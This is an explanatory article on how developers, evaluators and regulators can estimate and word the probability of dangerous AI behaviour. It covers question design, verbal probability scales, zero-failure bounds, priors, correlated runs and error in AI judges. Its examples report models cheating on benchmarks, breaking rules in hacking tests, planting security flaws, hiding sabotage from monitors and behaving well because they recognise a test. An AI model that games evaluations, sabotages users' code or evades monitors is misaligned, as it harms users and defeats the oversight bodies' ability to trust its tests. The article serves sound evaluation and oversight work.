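# Calibrated probability estimates of dangerous AI behaviour for oversight bodies

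## What is estimated, for whom, and how to state it so that it can be checked

A probability estimate of dangerous AI behaviour states how likely an AI model is to commit a defined act, such as a 3% chance that it will sabotage a customer's software within a year of its release. Dangerous behaviour here means acts that could lead to serious harm, such as sabotage, deceiving the people who supervise the model, or helping someone build a weapon. Oversight bodies need these estimates because they must decide whether a company may release a model, and with what protections, before anyone has seen how it behaves with millions of users. A set of estimates is calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 3% of the events given a 3% chance occur.

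Food regulators, intelligence agencies and climate scientists have long had to report uncertain judgements to decision-makers, and they have learned a good deal about how to word them, partly from experiments. AI risk assessment has much less to draw on. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found little research on how to measure the risk from the most advanced models. Some of the work that reports scores barely explains where they come from.

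### Who makes the estimate and who acts on it

The developer, the company that trains the model, holds most of the evidence, including training records, internal test results and logs of how customers used earlier models. It needs an estimate to decide which safeguards to build, and later to defend the decision to release the model.

An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's claims, usually with no power to stop the developer. To do this, it needs a claim specific enough to challenge. The developer Anthropic tried this arrangement in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that the company's own models would take harmful actions on their own initiative. They revised the text over several rounds with an internal review team and with METR, a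 nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both reviewers saw unpublished evidence and agreed with the report's overall assessment of risk, but doubted some of the arguments for it. Not every outside review is this open. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many audits called "external" are hybrids in which the developer picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and may be able to veto publication of bad results.

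An oversight body has a duty to judge developers' models and some power to act on its judgement. It may be a regulator, a state testing institute, or a company's own board or trust. The European Commission, for example, has strong powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. This enforcement begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

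An oversight body needs the same things from an estimate as the regulators who receive scientific advice on food risks from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, say that decision-makers need to know the range of possible answers and how likely those answers are. In their account, assessors describe the uncertainty and decision-makers decide what to do about it. A developer that describes its risk as "acceptable" has therefore made the oversight body's decision instead of giving it the number it needs to decide.

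### Belief, frequency and calibration

"Probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief, and AI risk assessments easily confuse the two. If a model plants a security flaw in 3 of every 100,000 coding tasks, the frequency is 0.003%, which anyone with enough logs could measure. A degree of belief is how sure an assessor is of something. For example, an evaluator who has seen two weeks of tests might give a 20% chance that the model's true rate is above 1 in 100,000. A one-off event, such as a particular model causing a catastrophe before 2030, has no frequency, so its probability can only be a degree of belief.

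EFSA's scientists treat a probability that expresses a degree of belief as "personal and temporal" (Benford and colleagues). It reflects what particular assessors know at a particular date, and has no single true value. Two competent evaluators with different evidence can give 2% and 10% for the same event without either being mistaken. The companion *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells assessors not to use its probability scale for how often an effect occurs in a population, though they may use it for the probability that the incidence exceeds a stated level. For AI, tests supply evidence about how often a behaviour occurs, and the oversight body wants to know how strongly that evidence supports a belief about that frequency.

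EFSA answers the usual complaint that degrees of belief are subjective by arguing that every assessment involves judgement, even when the data are good, because somebody has to choose the statistical model. The better protection is to compare the estimates with what happens. An evaluator who gives a 5% chance to each of 200 events should see about ten happen. If forty happen, the evaluator has been understating the risk by a factor of four, however good the reasoning behind each number. This check requires many estimates, because a single 5% event happening does not show that its estimate was wrong.

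Calibration is also not enough to make an estimate useful. If one new model in twenty has some dangerous habit, an evaluator who answers "5%" for every model will be perfectly calibrated but won't help a regulator identify the dangerous ones. Useful estimates also have to differ between safe and unsafe models. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts once the outcome is known, reward both calibration and this ability to tell models apart.

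### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators of AI models have mostly measured capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it does something when it has the opportunity. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, as saying that a system capable of a dangerous behaviour "might not be inclined to exhibit it". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models must consider propensities as well as capabilities. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives the ability to evade human oversight as an example of a capability and lawlessness as an example of a propensity.

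The rate at which a dangerous behaviour occurs depends on how often the model has an opening, how often it then tries, and how often its attempts work. Suppose one coding task in a thousand gives a model a real opening to plant a flaw, the model tries on one such occasion in a hundred, and one attempt in ten works. The result is one planted flaw per million tasks. If a developer reports only this final figure, the oversight body can't tell how that figure would change with the model's tools or access. Better tools might suddenly raise the success rate of attempts tenfold, and wider access to customers' systems would multiply the openings, even if the model were no more inclined to plant flaws.

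Researchers know much less about measuring propensity than about measuring capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer what they describe as the first formal framework for it. The standard model of capability, borrowed from educational testing, makes the chance of success on a task rise steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

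Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The second option is worth most on average, at 15 dollars. A timid model takes the sure 10 and a reckless one gambles on the 500. So they give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply two curves:

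P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

θ now marks where the model sits on a scale of, for example, risk aversion, and A stretches the curve so that its peak reaches 1. The result is a hill, with success likely between the limits and unlikely outside them. The team pushed models from six families up and down four such scales: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the habit of pronouncing on things one knows nothing about. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to further traits.

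The prediction on held-back tasks is encouraging for an oversight body, because the purpose of testing is to predict behaviour in situations nobody tested. The experiments were still quite different from sabotage, since the researchers induced the tendencies deliberately and measured them with easy multiple-choice questions. The hill shape also matters less for a dangerous behaviour, because no model can have too little inclination to sabotage. The lower limit therefore drops out of the formula, leaving a one-sided curve like the capability model's, except that it falls instead of rising.

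### A question that somebody can score

Nobody can score the claim "the model is dangerous" as right or wrong, because it has no date by which it must come true. Two years after release, a critic can point to an ugly transcript, the developer can point to the absence of any disaster, and both can say the record supports them.

Benford and colleagues ask that every question be defined so that somebody could, at least in principle, determine the true answer. They advise checking each word of a draft and replacing those that are ambiguous, such as "high", or that imply a decision, such as "negligible" or "safe", using numbers where possible. The definition must also specify the time, the population or place, and the conditions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for US intelligence analysts, similarly says that analysts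 should be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can later check whether the judgement was accurate.

Vague descriptions of events also distort the probabilities that readers infer. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from the UN climate panel's 2007 report. Readers assigned "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which leaves open what counts as extreme, than in one about a sea level rise of 4 metres. The psychologists acknowledge that other differences between the two sentences may have contributed, but they still recommend defining events as precisely as possible and keeping probability statements mainly for unambiguous events.

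For dangerous AI behaviour, seven things need fixing. The right-hand column fills them in for the claim "the model might sabotage its users' code".

| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Which act counts | The model plants a security flaw in code, and nobody asked it to |
| Severity | How bad the result must be | Losses of at least one million dollars |
| Exposure | How many chances the model gets | About ten million coding tasks a day |
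| Time horizon | When the question closes | Twelve months after release |
| Safeguards in place | What stands in the model's way | The developer's current monitoring, switched on throughout |
| Condition | What must happen for the question to apply | The developer releases the model to paying customers |
| Who rules | Whose verdict settles it | A panel of three that the regulator appoints, with access to logs |

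With an invented probability, the complete claim reads: "If the developer releases the model to paying customers with its current monitoring switched on, and they use it for about ten million coding tasks a day, there is a 3% chance that within twelve months the model will at least once plant an unrequested security flaw that causes losses of a million dollars or more. A panel appointed by the regulator will rule on whether this has happened." The developer, METR and the regulator can each replace the 3% with their own number and still be estimating the same event.

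Stating the condition and the safeguards makes the question clearer and also lets an assessor show the oversight body how much a safeguard such as monitoring helps. The assessor answers the question twice, once with monitoring and once without. If the answers are 3% and 4%, requiring more of the same monitoring will achieve little.

Two problems remain even with careful wording. The panel can rule only on sabotage that is discovered, so the answer will be "no" if the model hides its sabotage well enough. And if the estimate persuades the regulator to block the release, its condition is not met and the 3% can never be checked. A companion question that tests the same beliefs but closes within weeks eases both problems. For example, the assessors might forecast whether the panel will confirm at least one planted flaw when it audits 100,000 randomly chosen tasks from a limited trial in the first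 month.

A precise question also leaves out some dangerous behaviour. A model could do serious damage by deleting backups or leaking passwords, and neither would count under the sabotage question above. An oversight body therefore needs several questions, and should not treat the answer to any one of them as an estimate of the total risk.

### From a rate per task to a probability over a deployment

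Tests yield a rate per task, while the oversight body worries about what happens over a whole deployment. Converting one into the other takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the behaviour occurs on any one task. The probability that it does not occur on that task is 1 − p. If tasks are independent, the probability that it occurs on none of n tasks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one occurrence is everything that remains:

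P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of occurrences is n times p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the expected number is enough to calculate the chance of at least one occurrence.

At the rate in the earlier example, one planted flaw per million tasks, a model that handles ten million tasks a day would plant an average of ten flaws a day. The chance of a day with none is e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, so at least one flaw on any given day is almost certain.

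| Tasks | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The top row covers about as many tasks as an ordinary test. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A tester who runs a thousand tasks on this model has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the model will show the dangerous behaviour about ten times on its first day of deployment.

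The formula also gives the rate needed to meet a target. At ten million tasks a day, the rate per task must be below about 3 in a trillion to keep the chance of even one occurrence in a year below 1%.

The conversion also helps evaluators find inconsistent estimates. Ten planted flaws a day is about 3,650 a year. If the chance of a million-dollar loss that year is only 3%, then fewer than one planted flaw in 100,000 can lead to such a loss. Code review and monitoring may be that good, but an outside evaluator would want to see the evidence, and might not think to ask for it without the arithmetic.

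The formula assumes that p is known and that tasks are independent, and both assumptions can be badly wrong. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that the model never plants flaws and a 10% chance that it does so once per million tasks. The average rate is then one in ten million. Using that average in the formula with ten million tasks gives a 63% chance of at least one occurrence. The right answer is 10%, because an occurrence is almost certain if the model plants flaws at the higher rate and impossible if it never does. To account for uncertainty about the rate, the assessor has to apply the formula to each possible rate separately, then average the results, weighting each by the probability assigned to that rate.

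Dependence can likewise concentrate occurrences in time. Thousands of copies of one model share the same tendencies and may meet the same trigger on the same day. If occurrences are independent and average ten a day, at least one is nearly certain on any given day. If they instead come from a trigger that appears on one day in a hundred and causes a thousand occurrences, the average is still ten a day, but the chance of any on a given day is only 1%. Over a year, the chance of at least one such day is about 97%, assuming that triggers arrive independently. The expected number is the same with or without dependence, so it is the safer figure to report when nobody knows how the occurrences cluster. For an act so severe that even one occurrence is unacceptable, the oversight body also needs the chance of at least one.

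### Why "low" is a poor substitute for a number

Developers' published assessments often state their conclusions in words. For example, Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low" in 2025. Readers cannot score such a rating against what later happens. They also disagree about what it means, and often so do the people who chose it.

In 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had had in mind. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, their answers ranged from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, or from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Kent wrote in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that their duty had been to decide how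 likely an attack was and then find language that conveyed exactly that judgement.

Budescu and colleagues measured the problem in ordinary readers. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed each person 13 sentences from the climate panel's report containing terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely". For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group got no guidance, and a second could open the panel's official table of meanings at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every term. One of them saw the panel's official range and the other saw a narrower one.

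The panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities below 10%, but when the text gave no numbers, readers' median estimate was 33%. For "very likely", officially above 90%, the median was 86%, and a quarter of the volunteers placed one "very likely" statement below 70%. Readers interpreted every term as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Giving them a button that opened a table of meanings helped only a little. Printing the ranges in the text clearly helped. It lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, which is still high given that readers had the correct range in front of them.

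A follow-up found the same pattern beyond one American campus, in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample took the terms as closer to 50% than intended. An AI oversight board that reads "very unlikely" as one chance in three will be more alarmed than the assessor meant it to be, and may start discounting such warnings after a few come to nothing.

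US intelligence agencies dealt with Kent's problem by assigning numerical ranges to words. ODNI requires analysts who express likelihood in words to choose from fixed sets of terms, in which each term has its own probability range. EFSA and the IPCC have their own scales, and the three do not match.

| Term | US intelligence (ODNI) | EFSA (Benford and colleagues) | Climate panel (Budescu and colleagues) |
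|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest term on the scale | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Almost impossible: 0–1% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 5–10% | Under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–33% | Under 33% |
| Roughly even | 45–55% | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–90% | Over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–95% | Over 90% |
| Highest term on the scale | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 99–100% | Virtually certain: over 99% |

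EFSA has two more terms, "extremely unlikely" for 1–5% and "extremely likely" for 95–99%. Under their respective rules, an American analyst can write "unlikely" to mean 40% and a European food scientist can write it to mean 15%.

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence depends on the evidence behind the judgement. A reader of "We have moderate confidence that sabotage is unlikely" can't tell whether "moderate" weakens "unlikely". A report can avoid this by using two sentences, such as "The chance of sabotage is 3%. Our confidence in that figure is low because it rests on two weeks of tests."

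Fixed scales of probability terms work only when the numerical range is printed beside each term. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports containing ODNI's terms, and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term. Putting the ranges in a table one click away, or in a box that popped up under the cursor, made no substantial difference. A regulator that defines "low risk" in an annex should therefore expect most people to read the report without using that definition.

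A more basic defect of all these scales is that they do not distinguish among the very low probabilities that matter for dangerous AI behaviour. ODNI has no term for anything under 1%. EFSA's "almost impossible" covers both 0.5% and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 5,000, and the exposure arithmetic shows how much such a difference matters. Experts cannot fill the gap by intuition either. According to the National Academies, when members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude between members, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five.

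### The case for words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, partly because a number such as 3% implies a precision that nobody assessing a new AI model has. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and mislead, especially when officials use them to compare unlike risks or allocate resources. Words also leave room for honest disagreement. According to Budescu and colleagues, the climate panel chose words partly because its authors did not agree on a single value but could all accept a vague term.

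A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls ODNI's scale restrictive and cumbersome and says analysts are unlikely to use it. The writer argues that much of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails or phone calls, and that debating "likely" against "very likely" wastes time when the customer only needs to know that something is likely. This is true if the customer would do the same thing at 60% as at 90%, but not for a regulator whose rules change at 1%, because no everyday word separates 0.5% from 2%.

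False precision is the more serious worry, and giving a range mostly addresses it. An assessor who cannot defend 3% can say "between 1% and 5%" or "less than 5%". Benford and colleagues tell experts who find their own judgements too precise to adjust them until they no longer do. An assessor who cannot exclude any part of the scale should give the range as 0–100% and report the question as inconclusive. An oversight body learns far more from that than from "moderate". Budescu and colleagues add that readers probably disagree about what a term means more than the authors disagreed about the probability. If so, the vague word adds uncertainty that was not in the evidence.

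Some sources of doubt cannot be quantified, such as the possibility that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. EFSA requires assessors to describe these in words next to the figure, and to state that the figure holds only on the assumptions made about them. For the sabotage question, the answer might read: "Extremely unlikely (1–5%), assuming that the model behaves in use as it did in our tests." If the answer has to be shortened, the range is the part to keep. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which readers understood numerical ranges better than verbal terms, with or without a word beside the number.

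## Estimating a behaviour's rate from test runs

The most direct way to estimate how often a model does something is to give it many chances and count. To estimate how often a model introduces unrequested security flaws, an evaluator writes a set of scenarios, such as coding tasks in which planting a flaw would be easy, and runs the model on each one repeatedly. A judge, usually another language model because people are slow and expensive, labels each run as clean or as a failure. The observed rate is the number of failures, k, divided by the number of runs, n.

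Repeating each scenario matters because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same scenario can end in different ways. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called the sampling temperature, which makes results look steadier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the behaviour being studied. A model that plants a flaw in 3% of ordinary runs might never do so with the randomness switched off.

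The evaluator also has to decide what to count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published safety results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%, drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. If the true rate were above this range, a count of 4 or fewer would be very unlikely, and if it were below, a count of 4 or more would be. These are rates per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt. The rate per response was between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one bad response, and 1.2%, if all five responses to each were bad. Anthropic did not publish the total number of bad responses, which is needed to calculate the exact rate.

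### The bound when every run is clean

Tests for severe behaviours often find nothing. The observed rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. As with a deployment, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate per run. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A model with a rate above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of n runs.

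| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Failures per day at that rate, with ten million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 runs is compatible with a rate of 0.16%.

The 520 in the table is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur compared eight such test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has an 81% chance of passing the largest set without one. Clean results are still good evidence against common failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass AdvBench without a failure only once in 200 attempts.

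### How much the prior matters

The 95% describes how often the method works. It does not mean that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability, which is the sort of statement an oversight body wants. To say that, an assessor needs a prior, a description of which rates seemed plausible before the test. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After k failures in n runs, the assessor's updated belief is another Beta distribution:

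Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n)

The prior therefore works like a record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* imaginary earlier runs. A modest prior barely changes the estimate when there are plenty of real failures, but it can determine the estimate when there are none. The table shows what four assessors would conclude from the same 3,000 runs without a failure.

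| Prior | Average rate before the test | Average rate after it | Chance of no failure in the next ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1 in 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1 in 3,100 | 0.03% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 1 in 13,000 | 0.13% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 1 in 300,000 | 92% |

The second and fourth assessors both began with an average of 1%. The second thought the model's rate was probably close to 1%. The fourth thought that most models almost never plant flaws and a few do so nearly every time, so 3,000 clean runs all but ruled out that the model was one of those few. The second assessor now expects thousands of failures on the first day of deployment, and the fourth expects none. If the test had produced 30 failures, both would have put the rate at about 1%.

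Assessors cannot tell from the clean runs which prior is right. Records of how failure rates varied among earlier models would help, and an assessor who relies on a favourable prior should have to provide them. Otherwise a developer can choose a prior that makes almost any clean test look reassuring.

Kaur proposes reporting the evidence without choosing a prior, by stating how far the result should shift anyone's odds between two named rates. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter. Board members who disagree about the prior can each apply the same factor to their own starting odds.

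### Many runs of a few scenarios

All this arithmetic assumes independent runs. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios run 30 times each. A model that sees no reason to plant a flaw in one scenario will probably leave the code alone all 30 times, so the later runs add little. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. With m runs per scenario, the standard correction divides the number of runs by the "design effect":

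design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so 3,000 runs give about as much information as 194 independent runs. The upper bound on the behaviour's rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Running each scenario a thousand times would increase the effective number of runs only to 200. Writing 3,000 different scenarios and running each once would increase it far more, as long as the scenarios are not minor variations on a few templates.

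The design effect is a rule about variance, and Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the zero-failure formula is only a rough approximation. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which every scenario has its own failure rate and these rates follow a Beta distribution. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a + b = 1. If the average rate is μ, the chance that one scenario gives 30 clean runs is

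(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/30)

With 100 scenarios, raising this to the power of 100 and setting the result equal to 5% gives a bound of 0.75%. That is half the rough figure but more than seven times the bound for independent runs.

Runs in which the behaviour never occurs also can't be used to estimate ρ, because they show no differences between scenarios. The evaluator has to use a value from a related behaviour that does occur, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that case the test is only as informative as 100 independent runs, one per scenario, and the upper bound on the behaviour's rate is 3%.

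The correlation varies considerably between tests. Miller recalculated the margins of error for Anthropic models on tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was three times the naive one, but on another reading test it was only 10% larger. The problem is worse with human attackers. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count, and an evaluator who reports a hundred overstates the evidence.

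### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can flag harmless runs and miss real failures. Let f be the share of clean runs it wrongly flags, s its sensitivity (the share of real failures it catches), and θ the true failure rate. Then

observed rate = sθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, to AI judges. Suppose a judge flags 1% of runs, with a false-positive rate of 0.9% and a sensitivity of 80%. The true rate is then (1 − 0.9)/(80 − 0.9), or about 0.13%. In 10,000 runs, the judge would flag 100, of which about 90 would be harmless and about 10 would be real failures, out of roughly 13 in total.

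The result depends heavily on the 0.9% false-positive rate. If the judge actually flags 0.5% of clean runs, the estimated true rate is 0.63%, and if it flags 1%, the estimate is zero. Evaluators estimate these error rates by comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on a sample of runs. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample. If people had labelled 1,000 clean runs and 100 failures and found the error rates above, the interval for the true rate would run from zero to about 0.8%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so labelling more clean runs would narrow the interval much more than running more tests.

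Even that interval may be too narrow. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have had an infection. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) reports simulations with a true rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, in which the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 90% or 91% of the time.

When flags are rare, people can read every flagged run, which in the example means 100 transcripts. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If a test of n runs produces no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), where s is the share of failures the judge catches. A judge that catches one failure in five therefore raises a bound of 0.1% to 0.5%. This assumes the judge is equally good at spotting every kind of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of transaction agents with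 about that sensitivity, and concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the runs.

Repeated ratings by the same AI judge cannot replace human checking. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

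In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state testing body, used a language model as a monitor to search records of hacking tests for actions that broke the rules. The monitor found attempts by every model it examined. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still have missed some attempts, AISI presented the rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable as long as few false alarms remain.

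An evaluator can also allow for clustering and judge error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does so with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly redraws the data at random. For a safety test, each round would redraw whole scenarios, redraw the judge's error rates from the human-labelled sample, and re-estimate the true rate. The middle 95% of 10,000 results forms the interval. The method doesn't work when the test finds no failures, because every redrawn set is then also free of failures and the interval shrinks misleadingly to zero.

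### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for leading models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, based on 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the second-highest rate, 50.9%.

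Gray Swan builds scenarios in which the model can finish the task honestly or by breaking a stated rule, for example by shipping insecure code. The measured rate is a propensity, meaning the share of these chances to cheat that the model takes, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It is not a rate per ordinary task, because nobody knows how often such chances arise in ordinary work. If they arose in one task in a thousand, a model handling ten million tasks a day would cheat about 80 times a day at a rate of 0.8% and about 6,300 times at 62.8%. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that agents meet such chances many times a day and that small rates add up.

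With only 25 scenarios, cheating in just one can noticeably change a model's average. If each scenario counts equally, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, while a model that cheats in only that scenario, one time in five, scores 0.8%. The whole gap between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's best could therefore come from a single scenario, and we can't tell from the averages alone whether it does. The gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to come from one scenario, since a model must cheat in at least 13 of the 25 to reach 50.9%.

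Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results that vary widely between scenarios, which an average would hide. Gray Swan ran its cheating benchmark on Reflection's model, Beam, often with only five runs per scenario. In one hacking exercise, Beam broke the rules in 0 of 5 runs when it could succeed without doing so, and in 4 of 5 when it couldn't. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, and even 0 of 5 is compatible with a rate of up to 45%. In another scenario, Beam adopted an insecure fix in 6 of 44 runs. Pooling all the runs from the eight results that Reflection describes gives a rate of 22%, while weighting the eight scenarios equally gives 29%. An oversight body comparing two published rates should check that the evaluators averaged in the same way.

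The choice of scenarios matters even more. On CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is more than double its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. Still, on both tests it cheated far less than models from the Grok and Gemini families. Evaluators can reasonably use such tests to compare models, but they have much weaker grounds for using the percentages to estimate how often a model will cheat in deployment.

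More test runs will not correct for scenarios that differ from deployment. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. Regardless of that comparison, a model might fail only in situations that the test omits, and then a test with no failures puts no upper limit on its failure rate in use. An assessor who applies a test rate to deployment therefore has to argue that the scenarios resemble deployment and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test.

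### How far testing can go

Safety engineers faced the limits implied by the rule of three long before language models existed. Developers of life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have had to meet failure limits as low as one in a billion per hour of operation. In response to such requirements, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* whether anyone could show that software met them. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. They concluded that the reliability demanded of the most critical software often exceeds what anyone can demonstrate. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although, according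 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Engineers have tried to get around the limit by combining parts. If a program and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, the pair will fail once in a million only if the two fail independently. Confirming that they do takes about as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. The same problem arises when an AI developer multiplies its model's failure rate by the share of failures its monitor misses, because the flaws that are hardest to find in a model are also the ones a monitor is most likely to miss.

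One advantage for AI evaluators is that a test run may take seconds and cost little. At an assumed ten cents a run, the three million clean runs needed to support a claim that a behaviour's rate is below one in a million would cost $300,000, which a regulator could reasonably ask a large developer to spend. Finding three million scenarios that differ enough to count as independent is harder. If the tasks are long and each run costs $20, the same number of runs would cost $60 million.

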